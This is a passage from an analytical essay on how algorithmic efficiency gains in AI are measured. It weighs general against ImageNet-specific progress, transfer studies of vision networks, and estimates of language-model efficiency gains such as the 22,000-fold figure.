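ImageNet overstates general progress only if s is greater than (1 − b) × g. Here g is general progress, s is the task-specific gain on ImageNet, and b is how much ImageNet benefits from general progress relative to the average task, for which b is 1. If b is 1 or more, any task-specific gain is enough. If b is below 1, ImageNet understates general progress when s is less than (1 − b) × g.

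For example, suppose the 44-fold gain combines a 22-fold gain from general methods with a twofold gain from specific ones, and the same general methods produce a 60-fold gain on the average task. (These numbers are also invented.) Then b is ln 22 ÷ ln 60, or about 0.75. The 44-fold gain on ImageNet would be smaller than the 60-fold general gain, even if half of the methods used on ImageNet were useless elsewhere.

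Because b averages 1 and s is never negative, the gain on a randomly chosen task overstates general progress on average. Barnett's claim therefore holds for the average over many narrow tasks, but the gain on any single task may understate general progress.

Results on one benchmark can leave out the effect of a general method. The transformer accounted for the 61-fold gain in translation but contributed nothing to the 44-fold gain on ImageNet, because none of the networks in Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet comparison was a transformer. Games may also have progressed faster than image recognition. Hernandez and Brown calculate that, after the early savings in compute in Go and Dota 2, gains of only threefold and fivefold over five years would be enough for those games to overtake the ImageNet rate.

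A benchmark can also miss progress within its own field. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* compares two measures for language models. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, fell fairly steadily on a logarithmic scale. Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew slowly until about 2022, then increased dramatically after the introduction of FlashAttention, a more efficient way to do one of the transformer's main calculations. Someone who tracked only perplexity on short texts would have missed most of that change.

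Hernandez and Brown argue that their result has wider relevance because most of the techniques behind it don't depend on images. This is a good reason to think that s is not the whole gain, but it provides little information about b, because a technique can work on every task and still save much more compute on some than on others. Hernandez and Brown expect similar rates of progress in image recognition, language and games, though without much confidence.

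Forecasters may also need to take some account of task-specific gains. A reader who commented on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* suggested that a general method typically makes a problem feasible, and focused work on that problem then makes the solution economical. If that is right, other valuable tasks will see task-specific gains once people work on them. Forecasters should then rely mainly on general gains to predict when AI can first do a job, and add a typical amount of task-specific progress to predict when it can do the job cheaply.

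### Gains before the first measurement

Hernandez and Brown have another reason to think their measurement is too low, because it starts with the first system to reach the target score and leaves out the methods that made the score attainable. Their example is DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games. They guess that simply scaling up DQN to reach AlphaGo's level at Go might have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo used. A comparison with brute-force search, which tries every possibility, would produce a far larger number. They consider such numbers too large to mean much and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

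Other fields show a similar effect. In the selected SAT problems, Grace saw the largest speedups on problems that went from unsolvable within the time limit to solvable in a modest time. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) compares old and new programs for a type of planning problem and says that its averages considerably understate algorithmic progress. The new programs solve in seconds many problems that the old ones can't solve in any reasonable time, so no speedup ratio can be calculated for those problems.

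A similar pattern appears in how efficiently finished language models run. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older models couldn't solve at all, and by solving tasks more reliably. Whether they also needed fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces) depended on the benchmark. The comparison may understate the token savings, because the tasks that newer models solve include harder ones. These results apply to running models, though, not to training them.

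Erdil's argument about feedback leads him to expect slow progress on a task that no system can do yet, whereas Hernandez and Brown think that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability appears than afterwards. They say only that their comparison with brute force lends "some support" to this idea. The comparison shows a huge total gain, but that gain may have taken decades to accumulate, so it doesn't imply a fast yearly rate.

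Some of the missing gains also fall outside the period in question. AlexNet's advantage over earlier vision systems came from work done by 2012, so counting it would raise total progress in image recognition but not the rate between 2012 and 2019. Systems that opened up new tasks after 2012, such as seq2seq in translation and AlphaGo in Go, could raise the rate for AI as a whole, but their gains may not be general. AlphaGo looks ahead through possible moves, which is much easier in a game with fixed rules than in most other tasks.

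### The integer-programming puzzle

The hardest question may be what "general" means. Integer programming is a useful test case because it is a standard example of fast algorithmic progress. An integer program is the problem of finding the best plan that satisfies a list of constraints, when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. For example, an airline might look for the cheapest way to assign crews to flights, with a whole number of pilots on each flight.

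*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* reports that better algorithms made programs for such problems about 50 times as fast in two decades, doubling their speed roughly every three and a half years, while hardware became about 20 times as fast. An older comparison that Hernandez and Brown cite, on 1,892 problems, shows a doubling every 13 months for 21 years. They add that the head of a company selling this kind of software designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains. However, the comparison capped the time for each problem at 30,000 seconds, which made the old programs look better than they were. The two studies also cover different years and problems, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

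The reader who suggested that general methods make problems feasible also asks, in the same comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, whether improvements in integer programming count as general progress. Integer programming looks like a good benchmark for general progress because it is NP-hard, which means that a huge range of other problems can be translated into it and that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. But many of the improvements, perhaps most, exploit the structure of special classes of problems.

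The measured gain from such an improvement depends heavily on the test problems. For example, a trick might make one class of problems 100 times as fast to solve and have no effect on the rest. If a tenth of the benchmark belongs to that class, the average speedup is 100^0.1, or about 1.6-fold, using the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the speedups. If half of the benchmark belongs to it, the same trick gives an average speedup of 100^0.5, or tenfold.

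A method can count as general progress without helping on every problem. Most computer scientists doubt that any algorithm can solve all large integer programs quickly, so exploiting the structure of particular problems may be the main way to make progress. A solver that exploits hundreds of such structures can be general in practice if they are common in the problems that airlines, factories and power companies need to solve.

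The same applies to neural networks. A method that exploits regularities found in nearly all photographs is more general than one that exploits ImageNet's labels, but it may still not help with text. The boundary between g and s therefore depends on which tasks one includes and how one weights them. Two forecasters who care about different tasks could both be right even if they split the same 44-fold gain differently between g and s.

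## Do methods that do better on ImageNet do better on other image tasks?

If task-specific methods produced much of the progress on ImageNet, newer networks should lose much of their advantage over older ones on other pictures. Researchers have tested this on new photographs of ImageNet's categories, on other collections of web photographs, and on practical tasks that use pictures from satellites, microscopes and wildlife cameras. The advantage mostly survived on web photographs, but much of it disappeared on the practical tasks. These studies measured accuracy, not the compute that newer networks save, so they only partly show how much of the progress was task-specific.

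### New photographs for the same test

Developers have compared networks on the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures for years. If they keep whichever design scores best, they may gradually fit their designs to those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set of 10,000 pictures. They collected Flickr photographs of the same categories, uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's, and paid online workers to check them under instructions that closely matched ImageNet's.

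Every network did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and that of the best network from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking barely changed. ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place, AlexNet stayed in 64th, and a version of VGG slipped from 43rd to 44th. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

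Each point gained on the old test pictures came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. If later networks' lead came from tuning on the old pictures, each point gained there would come with less than one point on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder. They had recorded what share of workers agreed that each picture showed its category. When they chose new pictures that matched the original test set on this share, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. When they chose the pictures with the most agreement, it was 2.1 points higher than on the original. The labels were correct in both sets.

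They also give a simple model of how harder pictures could lower every score without changing the order. Each network has a skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Suppose the new pictures are hard enough to lower the value inside Φ by 0.34 for every network. AlexNet's accuracy then falls from 56.5% to 43%, and the best network's from 82.9% to 73%, close to the measured results. The gap between the two networks widens from 26 points to 30, although neither network's skill has changed. So a slope slightly above 1 doesn't mean that newer networks cope better with new pictures.

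These results make it unlikely that tuning to the test pictures produced much of ImageNet's measured progress. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that such tuning could still have raised every network's score by about the same amount. They also copied ImageNet's labeling procedure for the new test set, so they did not test for the labeling biases that Beyer and colleagues found. A cue that helps a network guess which of several correct labels is the official one could work just as well on the new pictures.

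In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt describe a less faithful copy of ImageNet, in which pictures were chosen by their captions alone. Networks trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on this copy. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to people favoring stereotypical examples of a category when they choose pictures by looking at them.

### Other collections of web photographs

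Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, moved on to different categories. They took 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% and tested them on 12 datasets, including photographs of food, birds, cars, pets and textures. Each network learned the new categories in three ways, which carry over different things from ImageNet:

| Training on the new dataset | What carries over from ImageNet | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
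|---|---|---|
| Freeze the ImageNet-trained network and train a simple classifier on its output | Architecture and learned features | 0.99 |
| Continue training the whole ImageNet-trained network (fine-tuning) | Architecture and a starting point for the parameters | 0.96 |
| Start again from random parameters | Architecture only | 0.55 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the results fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 that there is no linear relationship. The last row is the most relevant to algorithmic progress because it tests the network's design without what the network learned from ImageNet's pictures. Its average is 0.55, but the correlation was 0.29 and not statistically significant on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training pictures, and 0.86 on the larger ones.

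Kornblith and colleagues also found some clearly task-specific gains. Developers of Inception, a popular family of networks, used several training settings that slightly raised ImageNet accuracy. These included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully confident in the official label. These and two other settings together changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but made the frozen networks much worse on the 12 datasets, by about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 architectures. The researchers found the correlation of 0.99 only after retraining every network without these settings. The correlation was low and not significant for the trained networks that developers had published.

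The settings did much less harm when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. Dropout sometimes even helped if they also used it during fine-tuning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists dropout among the important innovations that researchers adopted because of their success on ImageNet. Whether dropout counts as a general method therefore depends on both the new task and how researchers reuse the network.

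### Networks that do worse on ImageNet and better elsewhere

Erdil's evidence for "overlearning" comes from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* by Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020). They used adversarial training, which looks for the small change to a picture that would most mislead the network, then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the changed picture.

Salman and colleagues tested the resulting robust networks on 12 datasets, 11 of which Kornblith and colleagues had also used. When they froze the networks, the robust ones matched or beat the standard ones on all 12. The largest gains were on two collections of tiny pictures of everyday objects, CIFAR-10 (from 81.3% to 95.5% accuracy) and CIFAR-100 (from 60.1% to 81.2%). When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the advantage shrank to three points on CIFAR-100 and less than one and a half points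 on every other dataset.

This shows that ImageNet accuracy is an incomplete measure of how useful a network is for other tasks, but it is weaker evidence that progress on ImageNet was overlearning. Salman and colleagues also compared six architectures at a fixed level of robustness. Those with higher ImageNet accuracy again did better on CIFAR-10, and the relationship was even tighter than among standard networks. Better architectures and robust training thus seem to be separate sources of improvement, and only robust training lowers a network's ImageNet ranking. Adversarial training also takes more compute, because searching for the most misleading change requires additional passes through the network.

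### Practical tasks

Like ImageNet, the datasets in these experiments consist of pictures from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) instead chose six tasks with pictures collected for practical applications. They fine-tuned 19 ImageNet-trained networks, from AlexNet to recent transformers, and tuned the training settings extensively for each one.

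Across all 19 networks, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better results. Among those above 70% on ImageNet, the relationship nearly vanished on most tasks:

| Task | Slope above 70% ImageNet accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.44 |
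| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use from satellite pictures | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A slope of 0.29 means that ten more points on ImageNet came with 2.9 more points on the protein task, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlations are low, so the individual slopes are uncertain.

If accuracy on another task stays flat as ImageNet accuracy rises, either the improvements don't transfer or the task has no room left for them. Fang and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which even a mediocre ImageNet network gets 99% right, so a better network can hardly improve.

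To tell the two apart, we need to know the best score that any method can reach on the task. Four of the six tasks come from Kaggle, a website where teams compete for the best score on a dataset. If the winners score well above every standard network, there was room for improvement that the better ImageNet networks did not achieve.

The eye-damage task, scored by agreement with clinicians' grades (1 is perfect agreement), is a good example. After adding training data, larger pictures and more varied distortions, Fang and colleagues got 0.896 with ResNet-50 and 0.890 with the deeper ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet. The winning team reached 0.936 by combining networks. One of these, an Inception-ResNet v2, scored 0.927 alone, while Fang and colleagues got 0.896 from the same architecture. The difference must have come from how the winning team trained and adapted the network.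 In Fang and colleagues' tests, stronger color and geometric distortions alone raised the score by about 0.03.

On cassava leaves, the winning team's three networks scored between 88.8% and 89.5% separately and 91.3% together, so that task also had some room for improvement. The satellite task probably had none, because every network above 60% on ImageNet classified more than 98.5% of its pictures correctly. Its flat line is poor evidence that transfer failed. For melanoma, Fang and colleagues found a stronger relationship with ImageNet when they counted correct answers instead of using the competition's measure, which rewards ranking malignant cases above benign ones.

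*BioBench* (2025) reports a similar threshold in ecology. It compares 46 modern networks on three tasks: identifying species, recognizing animal behavior in drone videos, and inferring the traits of specimens. Among networks scoring above 75% on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy no longer predicted performance on these tasks. The networks also differed in the images and captions they were trained on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

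### Architectures trained from scratch

Fine-tuning can hide differences between architectures, because every network has already learned useful features. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) avoided this problem in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* by training 500 architectures from random parameters on ImageNet and eight other datasets. They generated the architectures at random from a broad family that includes ResNet-like designs. For each of the other datasets, they calculated how closely the ranking of the architectures matched their ranking on ImageNet, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

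| Dataset | Categories | Match with ImageNet | Match with an ImageNet subset of similar category count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

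The result for concrete is uninformative because nearly every network got almost everything right. The negative values are more striking. Picking an architecture at random would have worked better for detecting power lines than picking one by its ImageNet score.

The last column partly explains this. Tuggener and colleagues made smaller versions of ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 and 2 categories. The ranking on the two-category version was almost unrelated to the ranking on the full dataset, even though its pictures came from ImageNet. Comparing each dataset with the version closest to it in number of categories raised the average match from 0.19 to 0.51. A control with all 1,000 categories but only ten pictures of each helped much less, so the number of categories mattered more than the number of pictures.

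Depth was one of the features that didn't carry over. The best architectures for ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers, while the best for power lines, natural scenes and CIFAR-100 had fewer than ten.

Random architectures are a severe test, and they differ from the successive designs that researchers adopted between 2012 and 2019. Training was also short, and errors on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 18% to 40%, whereas good networks get 5% or 6%. Tuggener and colleagues therefore retrained all 500 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs instead of 30. The errors fell, but they matched the ImageNet results no more closely.

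Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested the historical designs instead in *ImageNot* and got nearly the opposite result. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 pictures each, but made it as different as they could in other ways. It shares no categories with ImageNet. A program chose the pictures by their captions, and nobody checked the pictures. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

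Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known architectures on it from scratch, from AlexNet to the transformer-based ViT and the more recent ConvNeXt, with the same tuning budget for each. The nine finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower, at about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for the best network, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet, but on both datasets the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet. When they divided every network's accuracy by AlexNet's and compared the two datasets, the slope was 1.01 and the correlation 0.99.

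This is good evidence that ImageNet's particular categories and labels did not shape the main architectures of the period. Someone developing networks on the other dataset would probably have judged the same designs to be improvements.

### Reconciling the findings

The scale of the new task explains much of the disagreement. ImageNot has as many pictures and categories as ImageNet, and the ranking of architectures was exactly the same on both. When Kornblith and colleagues trained models from scratch, performance on ImageNet was strongly related to performance on larger datasets but only weakly related to performance on small ones. Tuggener and colleagues found that results matched ImageNet best on an insect dataset, which had the most categories after ImageNet, and worst on some of the datasets with the fewest categories. An architecture that can learn a thousand categories from a million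 pictures isn't necessarily the best for learning two categories from 8,000.

The strength of the relationship also depends on the range of networks compared. AlexNet is so far behind its successors that including it makes almost any relationship look stronger. Salaudeen and Hardt included it, as did Recht and colleagues, whereas the flat lines in the practical tasks appeared only among networks above 70% accuracy on ImageNet. This fits Beyer and colleagues' finding that early progress on ImageNet carried over to better labels more fully than later progress did.

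But the range of ImageNet accuracies can't be the whole explanation, because Kornblith and colleagues also used only networks above 70% and found a correlation of 0.96 between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy after fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues reproduced the strong relationship on CIFAR-10 with their own training setup. Their practical datasets were similar in size to the web datasets, and CIFAR-10 has as few categories as some of the practical datasets. They conclude that the difference between the practical and web datasets probably lies in the tasks, and suggest that web photographs are unusually similar to ImageNet.

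That is plausible, but similarity to ImageNet is a poor guide to the slope for an individual task. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet's photographs, yet they had the steepest slope of the six. The slope was almost flat for images of cassava leaves, which look much more like ImageNet's. Fang and colleagues also found that, for every task except the satellite one, a network's average score on the other practical tasks helped to predict its score, even after accounting for its ImageNet accuracy. So there seems to be some general ability that ImageNet doesn't measure.

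Most of the architectural gains on ImageNet seem to carry over to other web photographs. On medical or agricultural images, the early gains also seem to carry over, but the later ones do so much less. Neither result is much evidence about tasks that don't involve images.

### Transfer of accuracy and transfer of efficiency

These studies don't directly show how much of the 44-fold gain is general and how much is task-specific. They test whether networks that are more accurate on ImageNet are also more accurate on other tasks, whereas the 44-fold gain measures the reduction in compute needed to reach an old score. A method can improve either one without improving the other. VGG-11 is more accurate than AlexNet but needs more compute than AlexNet did to reach AlexNet's accuracy, while Hernandez and Brown's smoother learning-rate schedule saved compute but hardly changed final accuracy. Even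 if that schedule saved compute on every image task, comparing the accuracy of fully trained networks would not show this.

A difference in accuracy also can't be converted into a compute saving without knowing how accuracy on that task changes with compute. To take invented numbers, suppose a newer network scores half a point higher than an older one after the same amount of training. If doubling the compute adds half a point on that task, the new network's gain is equivalent to doubling the compute. If doubling adds five points, the gain is equivalent to multiplying the compute by only 2^0.1, or about 1.07. A nearly flat line on a practical task could therefore be consistent with a large saving in compute or with none.

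The only large reduction in training that these studies report comes from reusing a network already trained on ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Inception v4 came close to its best accuracy after 26 epochs on average, compared with 444 when it started from random parameters. This 17-fold speedup leaves out the compute used to train the ImageNet network. It also compares two ways of starting one architecture, so it doesn't measure progress between 2012 and 2019.

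A direct test would repeat Hernandez and Brown's measurement on other datasets. Researchers would train AlexNet from scratch on each dataset, take its score as the target, and count the operations that GoogLeNet, ShuffleNet, EfficientNet and the other networks need to reach it. The datasets should vary in size, come from both the web and practical applications, and include some on which AlexNet leaves plenty of room for improvement. Every network, including AlexNet, would need the same tuning budget, because otherwise the result would partly measure how well settings chosen for ImageNet suit the new task.

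If the datasets are representative of the tasks a forecaster cares about, and ImageNet's task-specific methods contribute nothing on them, the average logarithm of the gains estimates g. Subtracting it from the logarithm of ImageNet's gain leaves

ln(gain on ImageNet) − g = (b − 1) × g + s

If the average gain on other image datasets were 11-fold, ImageNet would overstate the general gain by a factor of 4. The difference could come from methods that work only on ImageNet, or from general methods that help more there. To find out which, researchers could remove one method at a time and check whether its gain also appears on the other datasets.

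Salaudeen and Hardt came close to this experiment. They trained AlexNet and later networks from scratch on a new dataset, which took about 800 hours of graphics-card time. From the accuracy after each epoch, one could calculate how much compute the later networks needed to pass AlexNet's accuracy of 40%. But they chose the version of each architecture with the highest ImageNet accuracy, such as ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-18. Such large networks use more compute than necessary to reach a low score, so the calculation would understate the gain unless someone also trained smaller versions.

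Recent work on compute savings has focused on language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* directly compares old and new training methods at several amounts of compute, and notes that few experiments have measured the separate contributions to historical gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates models' capabilities from many benchmarks instead of one, then looks for later models that match an earlier model's capability with less training compute.

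## Does a gain change with the target score and the amount of compute?

Even on a single task, the measured efficiency gain depends on the target score researchers choose and on how much compute the methods use. Either effect can look like task-specific progress. If ImageNet shows a 44-fold gain and another dataset an 11-fold gain, ImageNet may have more task-specific methods, or its target score may have been harder to reach.

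### Easy and hard targets

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how quickly the compute needed for ImageNet fell at five levels of top-1 accuracy:

| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

An old method can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so better algorithms save relatively little. For a hard target, the old method may need an enormous amount of compute or fail with any amount, and nearly all of the improvement then counts as algorithmic.

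In the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to published results, the gain depends on the target accuracy. The formula multiplies a compute term by a data term, so accuracy can't exceed the data term. With the methods of 2012 and ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, the data term is σ(1.783), or 85.6%. For a target of 60%, far below this limit, the formula gives a gain of about 230-fold between 2012 and 2017. For a target of 84%, just below the limit, the methods of 2012 need about 450 million times AlexNet's compute and those of 2017 need about 80,000 times, a gain of roughly 5,500-fold.

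The 2012 methods cannot reach 88% with any amount of compute. In the formula, the ceiling on the score rises to 88% only in about 2023. The compute needed then goes from infinite to finite, which can make the halving time almost arbitrarily short. The halving time of 0.67 months in the table therefore probably reflects this ceiling more than the speed of research.

Hernandez and Brown had also worried that the rate would depend heavily on the target, and were surprised that their doubling times for AlexNet's and ResNet-50's accuracy were so close (16 and 17 months). This is weak evidence that the target doesn't matter. They call the ResNet-50 comparison a "shallow investigation", and the 23-fold gain implied by OpenAI's compute figures would mean a doubling time of about 11 months. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy of about 76% also isn't a very hard target, and the halving time in Erdil and Besiroglu's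 table falls by less than a month between 60% and 76%.

The table also undermines Erdil and Besiroglu's suggestion that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target. At 60%, close to AlexNet's accuracy, the halving time in the table is still 7.7 months, about half what Hernandez and Brown measured, so most of the difference must have another cause.

Estimates based on a single target score can be even stranger for language models, because few models reach any given score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions an estimated gain of 30,000-fold a year at one capability level, but treats it as a dubious outlier.

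Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers, the smallest amount of compute used by any model that reached 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. But the improvement shared by all developers was only 7.5-fold. The 50-fold figure is larger because it is based on the most efficient model at each date, so it includes the effects of individual developers' private methods and of unusually efficient single models.

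Mertens and colleagues found that more compute could account for the entire improvement in the highest-scoring models. Erdil and Besiroglu found that algorithms look more important at hard targets, but the two studies made different comparisons. Erdil and Besiroglu asked how much compute an old method would need to reach a hard target. Mertens and colleagues compared the best models that developers actually trained, and the later one had nearly 5,000 times as much compute.

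### Parallel and diverging curves

Researchers often compare language models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Some loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest falls with training compute roughly as a power law:

reducible loss = A × compute^(−α)

ln(reducible loss) = ln A − α × ln(compute)

On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line, and α sets its steepness. If an old and a new method have the same α, their lines are parallel. The horizontal distance between the lines is the logarithm of the efficiency gain, so the gain is the same at every loss and amount of compute.

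If the methods have different values of α, the lines diverge. Solving each equation for compute and subtracting gives

ln(efficiency gain) = constant − (1/α_old − 1/α_new) × ln(reducible loss)

If the new method's line is steeper, the gain grows as the target loss falls. Reaching a lower loss takes more compute, so the gain also grows with compute. The size of the efficiency gain therefore depends on the point at which the two lines are compared.

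Ordinary algorithms can behave this way too. A program that takes 1,000 × N steps is ten times slower than one that takes N² steps when N is 100, but a thousand times faster when N is a million. Erdil and Besiroglu think something similar may have happened in image recognition, where some newer designs suit larger computers. They cite an experiment in which a miniature vision transformer did poorly when given only as much compute as a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits.

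### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate for language models assumes parallel curves. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, another standard collection of text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. It put the gain between 2014 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, close to the roughly 20,000-fold that the central rate gives over ten years.

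Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. They found no gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, in their data. They also warn that recent techniques may do little for small models, and that older designs can be more efficient than the transformer at small scales. Versions of their statistical model in which α could change over time fitted the data about as well as the version they chose. The historical record therefore doesn't show whether the curves are parallel. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also leaves the question open, because it has too few starting models across a wide enough range of compute.

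Whitfill also questions the estimated rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that loss falls with the amount of training data with an exponent of about 0.04, while experiments that keep the algorithm fixed find about 0.37. The rate is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so if the exponent is nine times too small, the estimated rate is nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. If the whole estimate were off by this much, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold, because the error compounds every year.

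### Testing the techniques one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which techniques produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Efficiency gain |
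|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method that adapts the size of training steps to each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way to encode the position of each word | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, which shapes the output of each unit | 1.17 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

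These gains are small, and they overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once, the combined gain was 1.33, although the separate gains multiply to 3.55. For the whole step from a pre-transformer network to the modern transformer, the combined gain was 7.9 instead of 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would perform worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it, so the test would exaggerate the importance of the new engine.

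The size of the overlap is uncertain. Curves fitted to many training runs give combined gains of 1.33 for the four changes and 7.9 for the whole step, but individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9.

Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other papers for three things they hadn't tested: mixture-of-experts (about 2-fold), better datasets (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold). This raised the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than the gain they wanted to explain.

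### A gain that grows with compute

The pre-transformer network was an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. A transformer compares tokens with one another directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at many sizes and found an α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. An early-style transformer had an α of 0.089, so its curve was nearly parallel to the modern one. Most of the change in steepness therefore came with the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

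The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. This agrees with the formula for diverging lines, by which lowering the target from 3.4 to 2.5 should multiply the gain by (3.4 ÷ 2.5)^4.17, or about 3.6, where 4.17 is approximately 1/0.067 − 1/0.093. Extrapolating to the compute that developers typically used in 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77-fold.

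Because the lines diverge, the gain also depends on whether one scales the new method down to match the old method's score or scales the old method up to match the new one's. If one extends the fitted lines to 10¹⁸ FLOP, a transformer needs about 26 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with that much, but an LSTM needs about 91 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP.

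The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. A widely used recipe from 2020, named after Jared Kaplan, put most of any extra compute into the model. With ten times the compute, it called for about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the developers of the Chinchilla model found that the two should grow by about the same factor. The recipes perform similarly at the small scales that Kaplan's group tested, but differently at larger ones. The estimated 3.7-fold gain by 2023 assumes that developers had followed these recipes.

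For a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their typical amount for 2023, they reconstruct the total gain over an LSTM as follows (the factors are rounded):

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because gains multiply, the paper uses logarithms to divide the credit among them. The two scale-dependent changes account for ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360), or 88%, of the total gain. That total, 3,360, is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The difference might reflect better data, better tokens, many small techniques or errors in the extrapolation.

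Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year over this period. Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, it kept increasing after 2017 even without improvements to the transformer. A statistical model with only a yearly term fits this increase as if new algorithms had arrived steadily. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law gives over ten years.

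### Progress against different baselines

When scaling curves diverge, the rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical except that each year's model is trained with more compute. Their efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold.

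Both measurements are correct. The growth against the LSTM reflects how badly an LSTM would do at larger scales, which helps little if a developer already has transformers. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend could predict rapid progress for years when nobody discovers anything new.

This makes gains on different tasks harder to compare. The 61-fold gain in translation is relative to seq2seq, an LSTM system, while the 44-fold gain on ImageNet is relative to AlexNet, which used about 85 times less compute than seq2seq. Because the gains differ in baseline and scale as well as task, the gap between them is weak evidence of which field had more task-specific progress.

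### How strong is the evidence?

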